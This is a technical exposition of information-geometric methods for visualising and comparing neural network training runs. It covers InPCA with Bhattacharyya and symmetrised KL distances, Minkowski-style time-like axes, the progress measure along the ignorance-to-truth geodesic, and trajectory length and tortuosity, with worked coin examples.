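Quinn and colleagues (2019) also derived these steps from the replica argument. Ordinary PCA on r copies needs only the table of inner products of the square-root vectors, which are 4BC^r on their scale. Centring this table, dividing by r and taking r to zero gives the centred table of 4 log BC, which equals W with their factor of 8. When r is a whole number, the table comes from real vectors, so it cannot have negative eigenvalues. A fractional r corresponds to no actual vectors, so negative eigenvalues can appear.

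Each negative eigenvalue gives a time-like coordinate, and each positive one a space-like coordinate. The names come from special relativity, where the squared interval between two events is the squared separation in space minus the squared separation in time. In the same way, the squared distance between two checkpoints in the embedding is

‖X_u − X_v‖² = Σₖ sign(Λₖ) (X_uk − X_vk)²

so that separation along a time-like axis reduces the distance. Quinn and colleagues write time-like coordinates as imaginary numbers, whose squares are negative. Mao and colleagues keep real coordinates and record the signs separately, which gives the same distances.

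With all axes included, the embedding reproduces D exactly. To see why, multiply the coordinates of u and v on each axis, attach the sign of the eigenvalue and add up. The result is Σₖ Λₖ U_uk U_vk, which is W_uv. The signed squared distance is therefore W_uu + W_vv − 2W_uv. Double centring sets

W_uv = −½ (D_uv − r_u − r_v + g)

where r_u is the mean of row u of D and g is the mean of the whole table. Since D_uu = 0, W_uu is r_u − g/2. When these expressions are put together, all the means cancel and only D_uv is left.

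The proof requires only that D be symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, and Mao and colleagues state the theorem for every such table. Even arbitrary numbers that meet these conditions have an exact embedding with up to m − 1 axes, so an exact embedding doesn't show that a few axes are enough.

### Three coins and a time-like axis

Three coins are enough to produce a time-like axis. Let their probabilities of heads be 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01. The fair coin has a coefficient of √0.495 + √0.005 = 0.774 with each biased coin, so its distance from them is 0.256. The two biased coins have a coefficient of 2√0.0099 = 0.199, and the distance between them is 1.614. Double centring gives:

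| W | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.066 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.387 | −0.420 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | −0.420 | 0.387 |

The first diagonal entry would normally be the squared distance of the fair coin from the centre of the three points, and in ordinary space it could not be negative. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.807 and −0.099. Their eigenvectors are (0, 1, −1)/√2 and (2, −1, −1)/√6, which lead to these coordinates:

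| Probability of heads | Space-like coordinate | Time-like coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2563 |
| 0.99 | 0.6353 | −0.1281 |
| 0.01 | −0.6353 | −0.1281 |

The biased coins differ only on the space-like axis, so their squared distance is 1.2706² = 1.614. The fair coin differs from each of them by 0.6353 on the space-like axis and by 0.3844 on the time-like axis. Subtracting the squares gives a squared distance of 0.4036 − 0.1478 = 0.256, as expected.

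The square roots of the distances are 0.506, 0.506 and 1.271. These can't be the side lengths of an ordinary triangle, because the direct route between the biased coins (1.271) is longer than the route through the fair coin (1.012), which violates the triangle inequality. With one copy of each coin, the Hellinger distances satisfy the inequality and both eigenvalues are positive, but with half a copy the smaller eigenvalue is already negative.

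This is because a fair coin can easily produce results typical of either biased coin, but each biased coin rarely produces results typical of the other. Quinn and colleagues give an extreme case from the Ising model. A magnet in an infinitely strong upward field and one in an infinitely strong downward field have no possible spin pattern in common, so the distance between them is infinite. A magnet in any finite field has some chance of showing the pattern produced by either infinite field, so it lies at a finite distance from both.

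A time-like axis makes some points look much further apart than they are. Suppose the biased coins have one chance in a million of landing on their less likely side. Each has a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.346 from the fair coin, which corresponds to a length of 0.588. In the embedding of these three coins, the fair coin is 1.246 away from each biased coin on the space-like axis and 1.099 away on the time-like axis. On the page, they are therefore 1.66 apart, nearly three times the correct length.

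Quinn and colleagues drew the same plot for 2,000 coins, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first axis was space-like and followed the coin's bias, and the second was time-like and followed its variance. Points at a fixed distance from the fair coin lie on a hyperbola in this plot, not a circle. If both axes have the same scale, two points joined by a 45-degree line are at zero distance, which physicists call a light-like separation.

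Different predictions always have a positive distance when all axes are included, but a plot with only a few axes can show zero or negative distances because it may keep a time-like axis and omit some space-like ones. Mao and colleagues note that some trained classifiers appear more than 4 units from truth, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2 and their signed distance on the first three axes is negative. A reader therefore needs to know which axes are time-like before judging any gap in an InPCA plot.

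### How much of the distance table a plot keeps

Mao and colleagues use two scores to measure what a plot with d axes preserves. Explained stress compares the centred table W with the version that the first d axes reproduce:

explained stress = 1 − √(Σ_{k>d} Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ²)

The numerator sums over the omitted eigenvalues, and the denominator sums over all of them. Because the eigenvalues are squared, negative ones count as much as positive ones of the same size. Keeping the axes with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the smallest possible squared error in W for that number of axes.

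The square root makes the explained stress lower than the corresponding share of the sum of squares. Mao and colleagues report an explained stress of 76% for the first three axes of their CIFAR-10 embedding. The part under the root is then 0.24², or 5.8%, so the three axes account for about 94% of the sum of the squared entries of W.

Explained stress can be higher than the explained variance of ordinary PCA, which adds up the eigenvalues without squaring them. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, the first axis has an explained variance of 50% but an explained stress of 90%. A long tail of small eigenvalues barely affects the stress, even if together they make up half of the total variance. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

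The second score, explained pairwise distance, looks at the original table D:

explained pairwise distance = 1 − Σ |D_uv − ‖X_u − X_v‖²| / Σ D_uv

Here the sums run over all pairs, and the coordinates X include only the first d axes. For the coins with probabilities 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01, the space-like axis alone has an explained stress of 88% and explains 86% of the pairwise distances. It reproduces the distance between the biased coins exactly, but puts the fair coin 0.404 from each of them instead of 0.256.

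The two scores can also disagree badly. With nine more fair coins added to the one-in-a-million coins, for twelve points in all, the space-like axis has an explained stress of 46% but an explained pairwise distance of −84%. The explained pairwise distance is negative because the errors add up to more than the true distances. Without the time-like axis, every fair coin lies 1.554 from each biased coin, instead of the true 0.346. When an embedding has strong time-like axes, a plot that omits them can be worse than its explained stress suggests.

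Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances sometimes give nearly the same embedding. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) applied InPCA to the probability densities that Meta's LLaMA-2 language model estimates from data in its prompt. Two axes preserved 91% of the pairwise Hellinger distances and 90% of the Bhattacharyya distances, and the plots looked almost the same.

### Adding checkpoints and changing their weight

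Researchers often want to place a new checkpoint in an existing plot without moving the old points. Mao and colleagues do this by measuring its distance from each of the m original checkpoints. They centre these distances with the means of the original table to get a row of values W_wu for the new checkpoint w, and then compute its coordinates:

X_wk = Σ_u W_wu U_uk / √|Λₖ|

They describe this as triangulation, since the distances to known points determine the position of the new one, but the formula as printed reverses the sign of every time-like coordinate. For an original checkpoint, the sum equals Λₖ times the checkpoint's entry in the eigenvector, so dividing by √|Λₖ| gives the original coordinate multiplied by the sign of Λₖ. Multiplying each coordinate by that sign corrects the error.

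A fourth coin with a 0.9 probability of heads shows the effect. In the embedding of the first three coins, the corrected formula places it at 0.342 on the space-like axis and 0.137 on the time-like axis, between the fair coin and the coin with probability 0.99. Its squared distances from the original three are each too small by 0.009, because the new coin lies slightly outside the plane they define. The printed formula puts it at −0.137 on the time-like axis, where its squared distance from the fair coin would be −0.038 instead of the true 0.112. The error matters when new points are plotted with the original ones. If every point in a plot goes through the formula, the error only mirrors the plot.

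The selection of checkpoints also affects the plot. Repeating a checkpoint in the table moves the centre towards it and gives it more influence over the axes. In the one-in-a-million example, the time-like eigenvalue is −0.81 with one fair coin and −2.01 with ten. The distances stay the same, but the axes change, so a three-dimensional plot shows a different part of the data. Saving many checkpoints early in training will therefore produce a plot that emphasises that period.

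Mao and colleagues use this effect in a method they call weighted InPCA. Each checkpoint has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The method centres the table on the weighted mean, multiplies each column by its checkpoint's weight, finds the eigenvectors, and then rescales them. This gives the same result as repeating each checkpoint in proportion to its weight, without enlarging the table. Changing the weights can rotate the axes and also mix space-like axes with time-like ones, a transformation physicists call a Lorentz boost. A checkpoint with zero weight does not affect the axes, and triangulation gives its position.

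The size of the table is the main computational burden. For the 151,407 CIFAR-10 checkpoints of Mao and colleagues, it has 22.9 billion entries and takes up 183 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. They kept such tables on disk and loaded parts as needed, and they note that a plot requires only the few eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Using more images makes each distance slower to compute but does not enlarge the table. For larger collections, they suggest finding the axes from a subset of checkpoints and placing the others by triangulation, though they did not need to do this themselves.

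### The first use on a neural network

In the 2019 paper, Quinn and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and recorded its predictions on 10,000 test images. Each point in their plots was a test image, not a checkpoint of the network, and was represented by the ten probabilities that the network gave to the digits 0 to 9. Two images were close together if the network made similar predictions for them, whatever the images looked like.

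The three plots show different epochs of training. (An epoch is normally one pass through the training images.) At epoch 1, when the network misclassified about 90% of the images, the points formed a shapeless cloud. Clusters had begun to form by epoch 20, and at epoch 2,000 there were ten, one for each digit.

The plots show how one network separates its inputs, and following its training requires comparing three pictures. They cannot show whether two networks learn in the same way, because each network is plotted as 10,000 points. They also don't test the averaging over inputs, because each distance compares just two distributions over ten outcomes. Mao and colleagues later represented each checkpoint as a single point.

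### Comparison with t-SNE, UMAP and diffusion maps

The usual alternatives to InPCA focus on near neighbours. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to match these probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. Diffusion maps place two points close together if a random walk of short steps easily leads from one to the other. In their 2021 review, Quinn and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which t-SNE and diffusion maps bring out local structure but preserve global features only roughly, for instance as clusters. InPCA avoids this compromise by placing the points in a non-Euclidean space, so distances in its plots cannot be measured with a ruler.

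Long distances matter for training paths. For example, whether two architectures take different routes from ignorance to truth depends on how far apart the routes are relative to their length. A method that mainly preserves neighbourhoods can stretch or shrink the gap between the routes.

The 2019 paper compares InPCA with t-SNE and diffusion maps on the cosmological model, but does not include UMAP. Quinn and colleagues sampled 50,000 combinations of the model's six parameters and gave all three methods the same Bhattacharyya distances, so any difference came from the embedding. The first axis of every method followed the strength of the density fluctuations in the early universe, which is the dominant feature of real data. The second InPCA axis followed the Hubble constant, the universe's present expansion rate. The second diffusion map axis followed the parameter that describes how the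 fluctuations vary with scale, and t-SNE recovered only the fluctuation strength.

Quinn and colleagues consider the InPCA result better because they had varied the Hubble constant over a wide range and expected it to appear among the main axes. That expectation is reasonable, but they compared the plots for only one model and didn't measure how well each plot preserves the distances.

InPCA has no settings to tune and always gives the same result for the same table. t-SNE depends on a random seed, a learning rate and the perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours each point has. Diffusion maps require choosing a diffusion parameter and an operator. A researcher using InPCA still has to choose the checkpoints, though, and that choice alone can change the axes.

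## Kullback–Leibler distance and its embedding

InPCA works for any symmetric table of distances with zeros on its diagonal, so it can use distances other than Bhattacharyya. Teoh and colleagues chose the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their embedding, isKL (pronounced "icicle"), gives explicit formulas for every coordinate of many standard statistical models, and the number of axes stays finite however many points there are. The embedding also places truth infinitely far from every network.

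### Evidence in two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from another distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The logarithm measures how strongly outcome y favours P over Q, and the sum averages this evidence over data drawn from P. Suppose someone tosses a coin to find out whether its probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.99. If it is 0.9, each toss provides 0.1445 units of evidence on average, so about 48 tosses move the odds from even to 1,000 to 1. If it is 0.99, each toss provides 0.0713 units on average, and the same odds take about 97 tosses. The first case takes fewer tosses because tails is strong evidence against 0.99, and a coin with probability 0.9 lands tails ten times as often.

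MDS needs a single number for each pair of points. Adding the two directions gives the symmetrised KL divergence, or Jeffreys divergence:

sKL(P, Q) = Σ (p(y) − q(y)) log(p(y)/q(y))

For the two coins it is 0.2158. The divergence adds up over separate images, as the Bhattacharyya distance does, and Mao and colleagues again divide the sum by N:

d_sKL(P, Q) = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c (pₙ(c) − qₙ(c)) log(pₙ(c)/qₙ(c))

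This average also behaves like a squared length and does not saturate as the probe set grows. It needs no replica trick, because r copies have exactly r times the divergence of one copy.

### Agreement at close range

For neighbouring distributions p and q = p + dp, log(q/p) is close to dp/p, so each term of the symmetrised divergence is (dp)²/p. These terms sum to the squared Fisher length ds². The KL divergence in one direction is ds²/2, the squared Hellinger distance between √p vectors is ds²/4, and the Bhattacharyya distance is ds²/8. *FINE* (2008), a method for embedding collections of distributions, relies on this agreement when it uses the KL divergence and the Hellinger distance to approximate the Fisher distance.

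The table compares the measures for two-class predictions, after rescaling them so that each equals ds² at close range.

| Change in the correct class | Symmetrised KL | Squared Hellinger, 8(1 − BC) | Bhattacharyya, −8 log BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| 0.90 to 0.9999 | 0.701 | 0.386 | 0.395 |
| 0.90 to 1 − 10^−12 | 2.543 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
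| 0.90 to 1 | infinite | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 9.006 | 6.408 | 12.916 |

Over long distances, the measures also differ in which pairs they place far apart. Symmetrised KL is largest when one prediction is uncertain and the other is nearly certain, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance is largest when both predictions are confident but contradict each other. The choice of measure therefore determines which kind of disagreement dominates a plot.

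### The Rényi family

Both measures belong to a family of divergences with an adjustable order α, whose properties van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect and extend:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α)

At α = 1/2, the sum in the Rényi divergence is the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC), so the divergence is −2 log BC, twice the Bhattacharyya distance. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL. It is symmetric only at α = 1/2. At every positive order, the divergence adds over independent inputs, so it doesn't saturate as the joint Hellinger distance does.

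Van Erven and Harremoës also show that the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises. KL in either direction is therefore at least twice the Bhattacharyya distance, so symmetrised KL, the sum of the two directions, is at least four times that distance. The ratio of symmetrised KL to Bhattacharyya distance is about 8 for distributions that are close together. It falls towards 4 for two coins that are almost certain to land on opposite sides, and it has no upper limit.

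For neighbouring distributions, D_α is close to (α/2) ds². Van Erven and Harremoës state this for "sufficiently regular" families without listing the conditions, and *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) proves it for one-parameter families under explicit conditions. Regularity is not a problem for a softmax classifier with finite scores, because it has finitely many classes and every probability is positive.

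Teoh and colleagues connect the whole family to the replica trick. They start from a general class of divergences, take the limit as the number of copies goes to zero, and obtain combinations of Rényi divergences. The argument that led to the Bhattacharyya distance therefore also allows other divergences.

### Splitting a product into two squares

What distinguishes symmetrised KL is its form for exponential families, which are sets of distributions that one can write as

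P(x) = h(x) exp(Σᵢ ηᵢ Φᵢ(x) − A)

Each sufficient statistic Φᵢ is computed from the outcome x. The natural parameter ηᵢ controls how much a larger Φᵢ raises the probability. The term A makes the probabilities add up to 1, and h is the same for every member of the family. Coin flips, dice rolls, bell curves and the Ising model all have this form.

For two members of the family, with the second marked by a tilde, h cancels from the ratio:

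log(P/P̃) = Σᵢ (ηᵢ − η̃ᵢ) Φᵢ(x) − (A − Ã)

The next step multiplies this by P − P̃ and sums over x. The terms in A vanish, because both distributions add up to 1. Each Φᵢ(x) becomes a difference between its two means, which leaves

sKL = Σᵢ Δηᵢ Δμᵢ

where μᵢ is the mean of Φᵢ. Any product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)², so each term splits into a positive and a negative square. The isKL coordinates follow directly:

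Sᵢ = (ηᵢ + μᵢ)/2 and Tᵢ = (ηᵢ − μᵢ)/2

sKL = Σᵢ [(ΔSᵢ)² − (ΔTᵢ)²]

Each Sᵢ is a space-like coordinate and each Tᵢ a time-like one, so a family with K natural parameters needs at most 2K axes.

A coin that lands heads with probability p has one natural parameter, η = log(p/(1 − p)). Its statistic is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the statistic's mean is p.

| Probability of heads | η | μ | S | T |
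|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.900 | 1.549 | 0.649 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.990 | 2.793 | 1.803 |
| Change | 2.398 | 0.090 | 1.244 | 1.154 |

The squared distance is 1.244² − 1.154² = 0.216, which matches the direct calculation. Any number of coins fits exactly on these two axes. When Teoh and colleagues embedded the coins with other Rényi orders, the widths of successive axes shrank geometrically, and only order 1 needed just two axes.

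The formula also saves computation. A 128×128 Ising grid has 2^16,384 patterns of spins, far too many to list, but isKL needs only the average energy and magnetisation, which Teoh and colleagues estimated by simulation. Their plot includes a light-like separation. Below a critical temperature, a large magnet can point up or down without any external field. These two states have the same natural parameters, so Δη and their distance are both 0, but their magnetisations differ and the plot shows a wide gap between them.

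*A Minkowski embedding to understand Markov dynamics* (Andrieux, 2025) extends the construction to Markov chains, systems that jump between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Its example is a molecular motor with two parameters, which fits on two space-like and two time-like axes however many states the motor has.

The advantage can disappear outside exponential families. Teoh and colleagues got nearly the same picture with every Rényi order they tried on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails.

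### The freedom to rescale

The coordinates S and T are not unique. Multiplying η by a positive number λ and dividing μ by λ leaves the product of their changes alone, so the coordinates

S = (λη + μ/λ)/2 and T = (λη − μ/λ)/2

give the same distances. A change of λ is a Lorentz boost, like the one that reweighting checkpoints can produce in InPCA. It can also remove a clash of units, since η and μ may be measured on quite different scales.

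Teoh and colleagues choose λ by centring the coordinates and minimising the sum of their squares, which gives λ⁴ = Var(μ)/Var(η). For coins spread evenly in Fisher distance, λ is 0.335. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 then changes S by 0.5364 and T by 0.2681, and the squared distance is still 0.216. In the plot, the two coins are now 0.60 apart instead of 1.70, much closer to the correct length of 0.46.

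Classical MDS arrives at the same scale by itself. For one natural parameter and m points, Teoh and colleagues' result gives the two eigenvalues

Λ = (m/2) [Cov(η, μ) ± √(Var(η) Var(μ))]

where Cov is the covariance. The negative eigenvalue vanishes if η and μ rise in exact proportion, so the time-like axis measures how far the relation between them departs from a straight line. Three coins with probabilities 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01 need a time-like axis under the Bhattacharyya distance, but under symmetrised KL they lie on an ordinary straight line with the fair coin halfway along. Adding a coin with probability 0.9 brings the time-like axis back. For the coins spread evenly in Fisher distance, the correlation between η and μ is 0.90, and the negative eigenvalue is about 5% of the size of the positive one.

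With several natural parameters, each pair of coordinates has its own λ, and further rotations and boosts can mix the pairs.

### The limit for a classifier

A softmax prediction over C classes is a die with C sides. It has one sufficient statistic for each of the first C − 1 classes, which records whether the label is that class. The means of these statistics are the predicted probabilities. The natural parameters are log(p(c)/p(C)), the raw score for class c minus the raw score for class C. The CIFAR-10 training images together have 450,000 statistics, one for each dimension of the prediction space, so the embedding needs at most 900,000 axes, two per statistic, as Mao and colleagues note.

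This limit cannot explain a low-dimensional picture. The table of 151,407 CIFAR-10 checkpoints needs at most 151,406 axes under any distance, which is already far below 900,000. Having fewer weights does not lower the limit, because weights are not natural parameters. As the weights of even a small network change, its raw scores can trace a curved surface that extends in many directions. For example, Teoh and colleagues embed the predictions that a sum of two decaying exponentials makes at three times. This model has two decay rates but three natural parameters.

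Few axes would be needed if the scores moved in few directions. Suppose training only multiplied all of a network's scores, on every image, by the same growing factor β. The network's predictions would then form an exponential family with the single natural parameter β, and two axes would contain the whole path for any number of images. If the correct class always had the highest score, the path would start at ignorance, where β = 0, and approach truth as β grew without bound.

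Quinn and colleagues suggest using this relation in reverse, as a test for data without a known model. If the isKL eigenvalues drop to zero, allowing for noise, after K space-like and K time-like axes, an exponential family with K parameters may have produced the data. A steady decline, which the other Rényi orders also show, is not enough. The test also needs well over 2K points, since a smaller data set has few axes in any case.

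### Truth at infinity

When one of the points is truth, P∗, KL is finite in one direction and infinite in the other. If a checkpoint gives the correct class probability p on an image, KL(P∗‖P) is −log p, the cross-entropy loss. In KL(P‖P∗), a wrong class with predicted probability q contributes q log(q/0), which is infinite because a softmax never makes q exactly 0. The symmetrised divergence is therefore infinite too, even for a network that gives the correct class probability 0.999999 on every image.

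The Rényi family shows how truth recedes. Let L be a checkpoint's average cross-entropy loss. For an order α between 0 and 1, the rules of van Erven and Harremoës give L for the divergence of truth from the checkpoint and αL/(1 − α) for the reverse. Adding the two and dividing by α, so that all orders match ds² at close range, gives

L / (α(1 − α))

This is smallest at the Bhattacharyya order, α = 1/2, where it equals 4L. It rises to 11L at α = 0.9 and 101L at α = 0.99, and grows without bound as α approaches 1.

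The distance grows to infinity slowly, however. A prediction of 0.9 is 0.701 away from 0.9999 and 2.543 away from 1 − 10^−12. Each further tenfold cut in the second prediction's gap from 1 adds about 0.23, which is the first prediction's gap, 0.1, times log 10. If the first prediction were 0.99, each cut would add only 0.023. Growing confidence therefore separates a checkpoint mainly from those with less confident predictions on the same images, and isKL plots of trained networks spread out the end of training. The path from 0.99 to complete certainty has a Fisher length of only 0.20, although the direct distance between its ends is infinite. This is possible because symmetrised KL does not obey the triangle inequality.

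Computer arithmetic can also make the distance between two networks infinite. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so a class whose score is more than about 104 below the highest one gets a stored probability of 0. If the other network gives this class a positive probability, the formula returns infinity, and if both store 0, the result is undefined. A single such entry in the distance table prevents double centring, because it makes the mean of its row infinite or undefined.

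A common way to handle logarithms of zero is clipping, which replaces every probability below a small floor ε with ε and then rescales the rest. This gives truth a finite position, but that position depends on ε. With ten classes, the symmetrised divergence between ignorance and clipped truth is 0.9 log(1/ε), which is 12.4 for ε = 10^−6 and 24.9 for ε = 10^−12. The same change in ε moves −8 log BC only from 9.14 to 9.21. In a plot of the symmetrised divergence that includes clipped truth, the centre, leading axes and explained stress would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary setting. Clipping also erases differences between probabilities below the floor.

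For pairs of networks, saving the raw scores avoids the problem. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a constant for that image, and these constants cancel, so the divergence on each image is

Σ_c (p(c) − q(c)) (z(c) − w(c))

where z and w are the two networks' scores. A probability that rounds to 0 does no harm here, because it only multiplies a finite difference. Truth has no finite scores, so it still needs a different definition. Label smoothing provides one. Mao and colleagues trained their ImageNet residual networks towards a target that gives the correct class 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 999 classes. This target contains no zeros, and its symmetrised divergence from ignorance is 8.18, without any clipping.

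## Measuring progress and comparing whole trajectories

The distances described so far compare two checkpoints. A training run is a sequence of checkpoints, so comparing two runs also requires choosing which checkpoints to pair. Pairing them by epoch, the obvious choice, can make two runs look different when they follow the same path at different speeds.

Suppose two networks follow the same geodesic from ignorance to truth on ten-class images. One covers a tenth of the path per epoch and arrives after ten epochs, while the other covers a fifth per epoch, arrives after five and stays there. The Bhattacharyya distance between them is 0.209 at epoch 5 and averages 0.069 over the ten epochs. Mao and colleagues report a distance of about 0.15 between the trajectories of two different CIFAR-10 configurations. A difference in speed alone can therefore produce nearly half that distance.

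### Progress along the geodesic

Mao and colleagues replace the epoch with a measure of how far a network has come. Their reference is the geodesic from ignorance to truth, on which a number α marks the position, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth. For each checkpoint, they look for the nearest point on this line:

s = the value of α that minimises (1/N) Σₙ arccos BC(pₙ, gₙ(α))

Here pₙ is the checkpoint's prediction for image n, gₙ(α) is the prediction at position α on the geodesic, and BC is the Bhattacharyya coefficient. A numerical search finds s, the checkpoint's progress. The midpoint of the geodesic, where the correct class has probability 0.658 on every image, has progress 0.5.

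Two runs rarely have checkpoints at the same progress, so the next step fills in the gaps. If one checkpoint has progress s₁ and the next has s₂, then a progress of s between them corresponds to the fraction

α = (s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁)

of the way from one to the other. Each image's prediction moves by this fraction along the great circle that joins its two saved values. The run becomes a continuous curve P(s), and the distance between two runs is

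d_traj = ∫₀¹ d_B(P(s), Q(s)) ds

which is the average Bhattacharyya distance between them at equal progress. For the slow and the fast network it is zero. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, use the same definition and approximate the integral on an evenly spaced grid.

The procedure works best when progress rises steadily. If progress falls for a while, several points on a run can share the same value, and the formula does not determine which one to use. A run that stops at a progress of 0.9 has no point for larger values of s. When Mao and colleagues compared configurations, they used only networks that had reached zero training error. This excludes most runs that stop short of 1, but not all, because a network can classify every image correctly and still have a progress below 1. The progress of an interpolated point can also differ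 from s unless both of its neighbours lie on the geodesic.

### How progress relates to error

In Mao and colleagues' data, progress closely follows the share of images a network misclassifies. The R², the proportion of variance in one quantity that the other accounts for, is 0.95 for training error and 0.88 for test error. Progress measured on the training images agrees even more closely with progress measured on the test images, with an R² of 0.99.

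The agreement weakens late in training. At low error, AllCNN, a purely convolutional network, has markedly less progress than the other architectures, and the large residual network has markedly more. Some AllCNN networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, had no training errors but had not reached a progress of 1. Networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also generally ended with less progress. Both results make sense if progress reflects confidence as well as correctness. Every point on the geodesic beyond ignorance has zero error, because the correct class has the highest probability, but progress along the geodesic ranges from 0 to 1.

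The opposite failure is more serious. Mao and colleagues show that if a network is completely confident on every image, whether right or wrong, its progress is 1 whenever its error is below 1 − 1/√C. For ten classes this threshold is 68%, so such a network could mislabel two images out of three and still count as having reached the truth. The bound is conservative, since minimising their expression exactly raises the threshold to 75%.

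This happens because progress is measured using the average angle. Suppose each prediction lies on its own arc from ignorance to truth, at position αₙ. The average angle to the geodesic's point α is then proportional to the average of |αₙ − α|, and the median of the αₙ minimises it. Progress is thus a kind of median over images, so it does not depend on how far off the minority is. The Fisher–Rao distance, which adds up squared angles, would give the mean instead. The table shows what each rule gives for a fully confident network with ten classes.

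| Error | Progress, average angle | Progress, Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 68% | 1 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

With squared angles, even a small share of confident errors keeps progress below 1. In the 2025 thesis, Mao still uses the average angle but moves the warning about progress and error from an appendix into the main text.

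Real networks are rarely so confident about so many wrong answers on their training images, and Mao and colleagues report few such cases. But they found some models with very high progress on the test images despite substantial error, so progress on test images should be read alongside the error rate.

### Measuring against a line that networks do not follow

Along the geodesic, the predictions for all images move towards the truth together, whereas real networks learn some images early and others late. Mao and colleagues found that training trajectories lie close to the geodesic at the start and the end but far from it in between.

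This does not invalidate the comparison, because d_traj is small when two runs depart from the line in the same way and large when they depart in different ways. But the progress index is less well determined in the middle of training. In the extreme case, where a network has fully learned half of the images and has learned nothing about the other half, every point on the geodesic is equally near and progress has no definite value. Progress would be 0 with 49% of the images learned and 1 with 51%. Actual predictions are spread out more evenly, which smooths the jump. But if a network learns many images in quick succession, its progress can still jump from one checkpoint to the next, and much of the middle of the integral is then made up of interpolated points.

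The integral over s also omits movement at right angles to the geodesic. If a network rearranges its predictions without getting nearer to the truth, its progress s stays the same, so the detour adds nothing to the integral. Two runs could differ a great deal during such a detour and still have a small trajectory distance.

Training error could also serve as the index, and it needs no reference line. Mao and colleagues remark that it would probably have led to similar conclusions, which they infer from the high correlation between error and progress, not from a second analysis. This seems right for most of training. The two indices would differ mainly at the end. Once a network makes no errors, all its later checkpoints share the same index, even though the probability of the correct class may still be rising from 0.6 to 0.999. The geodesic could not be compared with any run, because its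 error is zero throughout. An AllCNN and a large residual network would also be compared at different levels of confidence, so part of the distance between them would reflect a difference in confidence that matching by progress would have removed.

### Tube width

Comparing runs at equal progress also helps measure how much the random starting weights matter. Mao and colleagues averaged the probabilities of runs that differ only in those weights at each value of progress. The tube width is the Bhattacharyya distance from each run to this average, with the runs pictured as a bundle around a central path.

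The median tube width was about 0.05 throughout training. On the test images, it grew slightly with progress. On both sets, it was larger near the end for networks trained with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images). Mao and colleagues conclude that networks with different starting weights follow very similar trajectories.

The figure of 0.05 measures the distance from a run to the centre of the bundle, not the distance between two runs. The Bhattacharyya distance behaves like a squared length, and for ten points in ordinary space, the average squared distance between a pair is 20/9 times the average squared distance to their mean. By that ratio, the average distance between two runs would be about 0.11, which is not negligible beside the 0.15 or so between different configurations. The runs are close together compared with the distance of 1.151 from ignorance to truth,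 but the random start accounts for a noticeable part of the remaining variation.

### The length of a path

A different approach measures each run by itself. Ramesh and colleagues define the length of a trajectory by adding up its small steps:

Length = 2 ∫ √d_B(P(t), P(t + dt))

The square root turns each squared length back into a length. Without it, recording twice as many checkpoints along a smooth path would halve the total. On this scale, the geodesic, the shortest path through prediction space from ignorance to truth, has a length of 1.77 for ten classes.

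Ramesh and colleagues treat the ratio of a training run's path length to the geodesic's length as a measure of inefficiency. The ratio can exceed 1, they write, either because no setting of the network's weights produces the predictions on the geodesic or because the training procedure takes steps in other directions. Their 2023 paper compared ordinary supervised training with episodic meta-learning, in which a network trains on a stream of small tasks, each with only a few classes. When the tasks had very few classes, the meta-learning path was about 40 times as long, although both methods ended with similar predictions.

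Length does not depend on speed, and it includes the sideways movement that progress leaves out. But two runs of equal length may follow different routes, so length cannot replace the trajectory distance. The measured length also depends on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint, because back-and-forth movement between two saves goes unrecorded.

### The tortuosity of internal representations

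*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) applies path length to a network's internal activations instead of its predictions. At each checkpoint, the network processes the same set of examples, and the values of one hidden layer form a table with one row per example. The table's covariance matrix records how much each hidden unit varies across examples and which units vary together. Dividing this matrix by the total variance gives a state ρ, much as dividing counts by their sum gives probabilities.

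The distance between two states ρ and σ is the Bures distance:

d = √(2 − 2F), with F = Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the two states have the same principal directions, F is the Bhattacharyya coefficient between their shares of variance along those directions, and d is the Hellinger distance on the √p scale. The path length L is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints, and the displacement D is the distance from the first checkpoint to the last. Their ratio L/D, called the tortuosity, equals 1 for a direct path and cannot be smaller, because the Bures distance obeys the triangle inequality. The square root of the Bhattacharyya distance does not obey it, so a ratio computed from that quantity could fall below 1.

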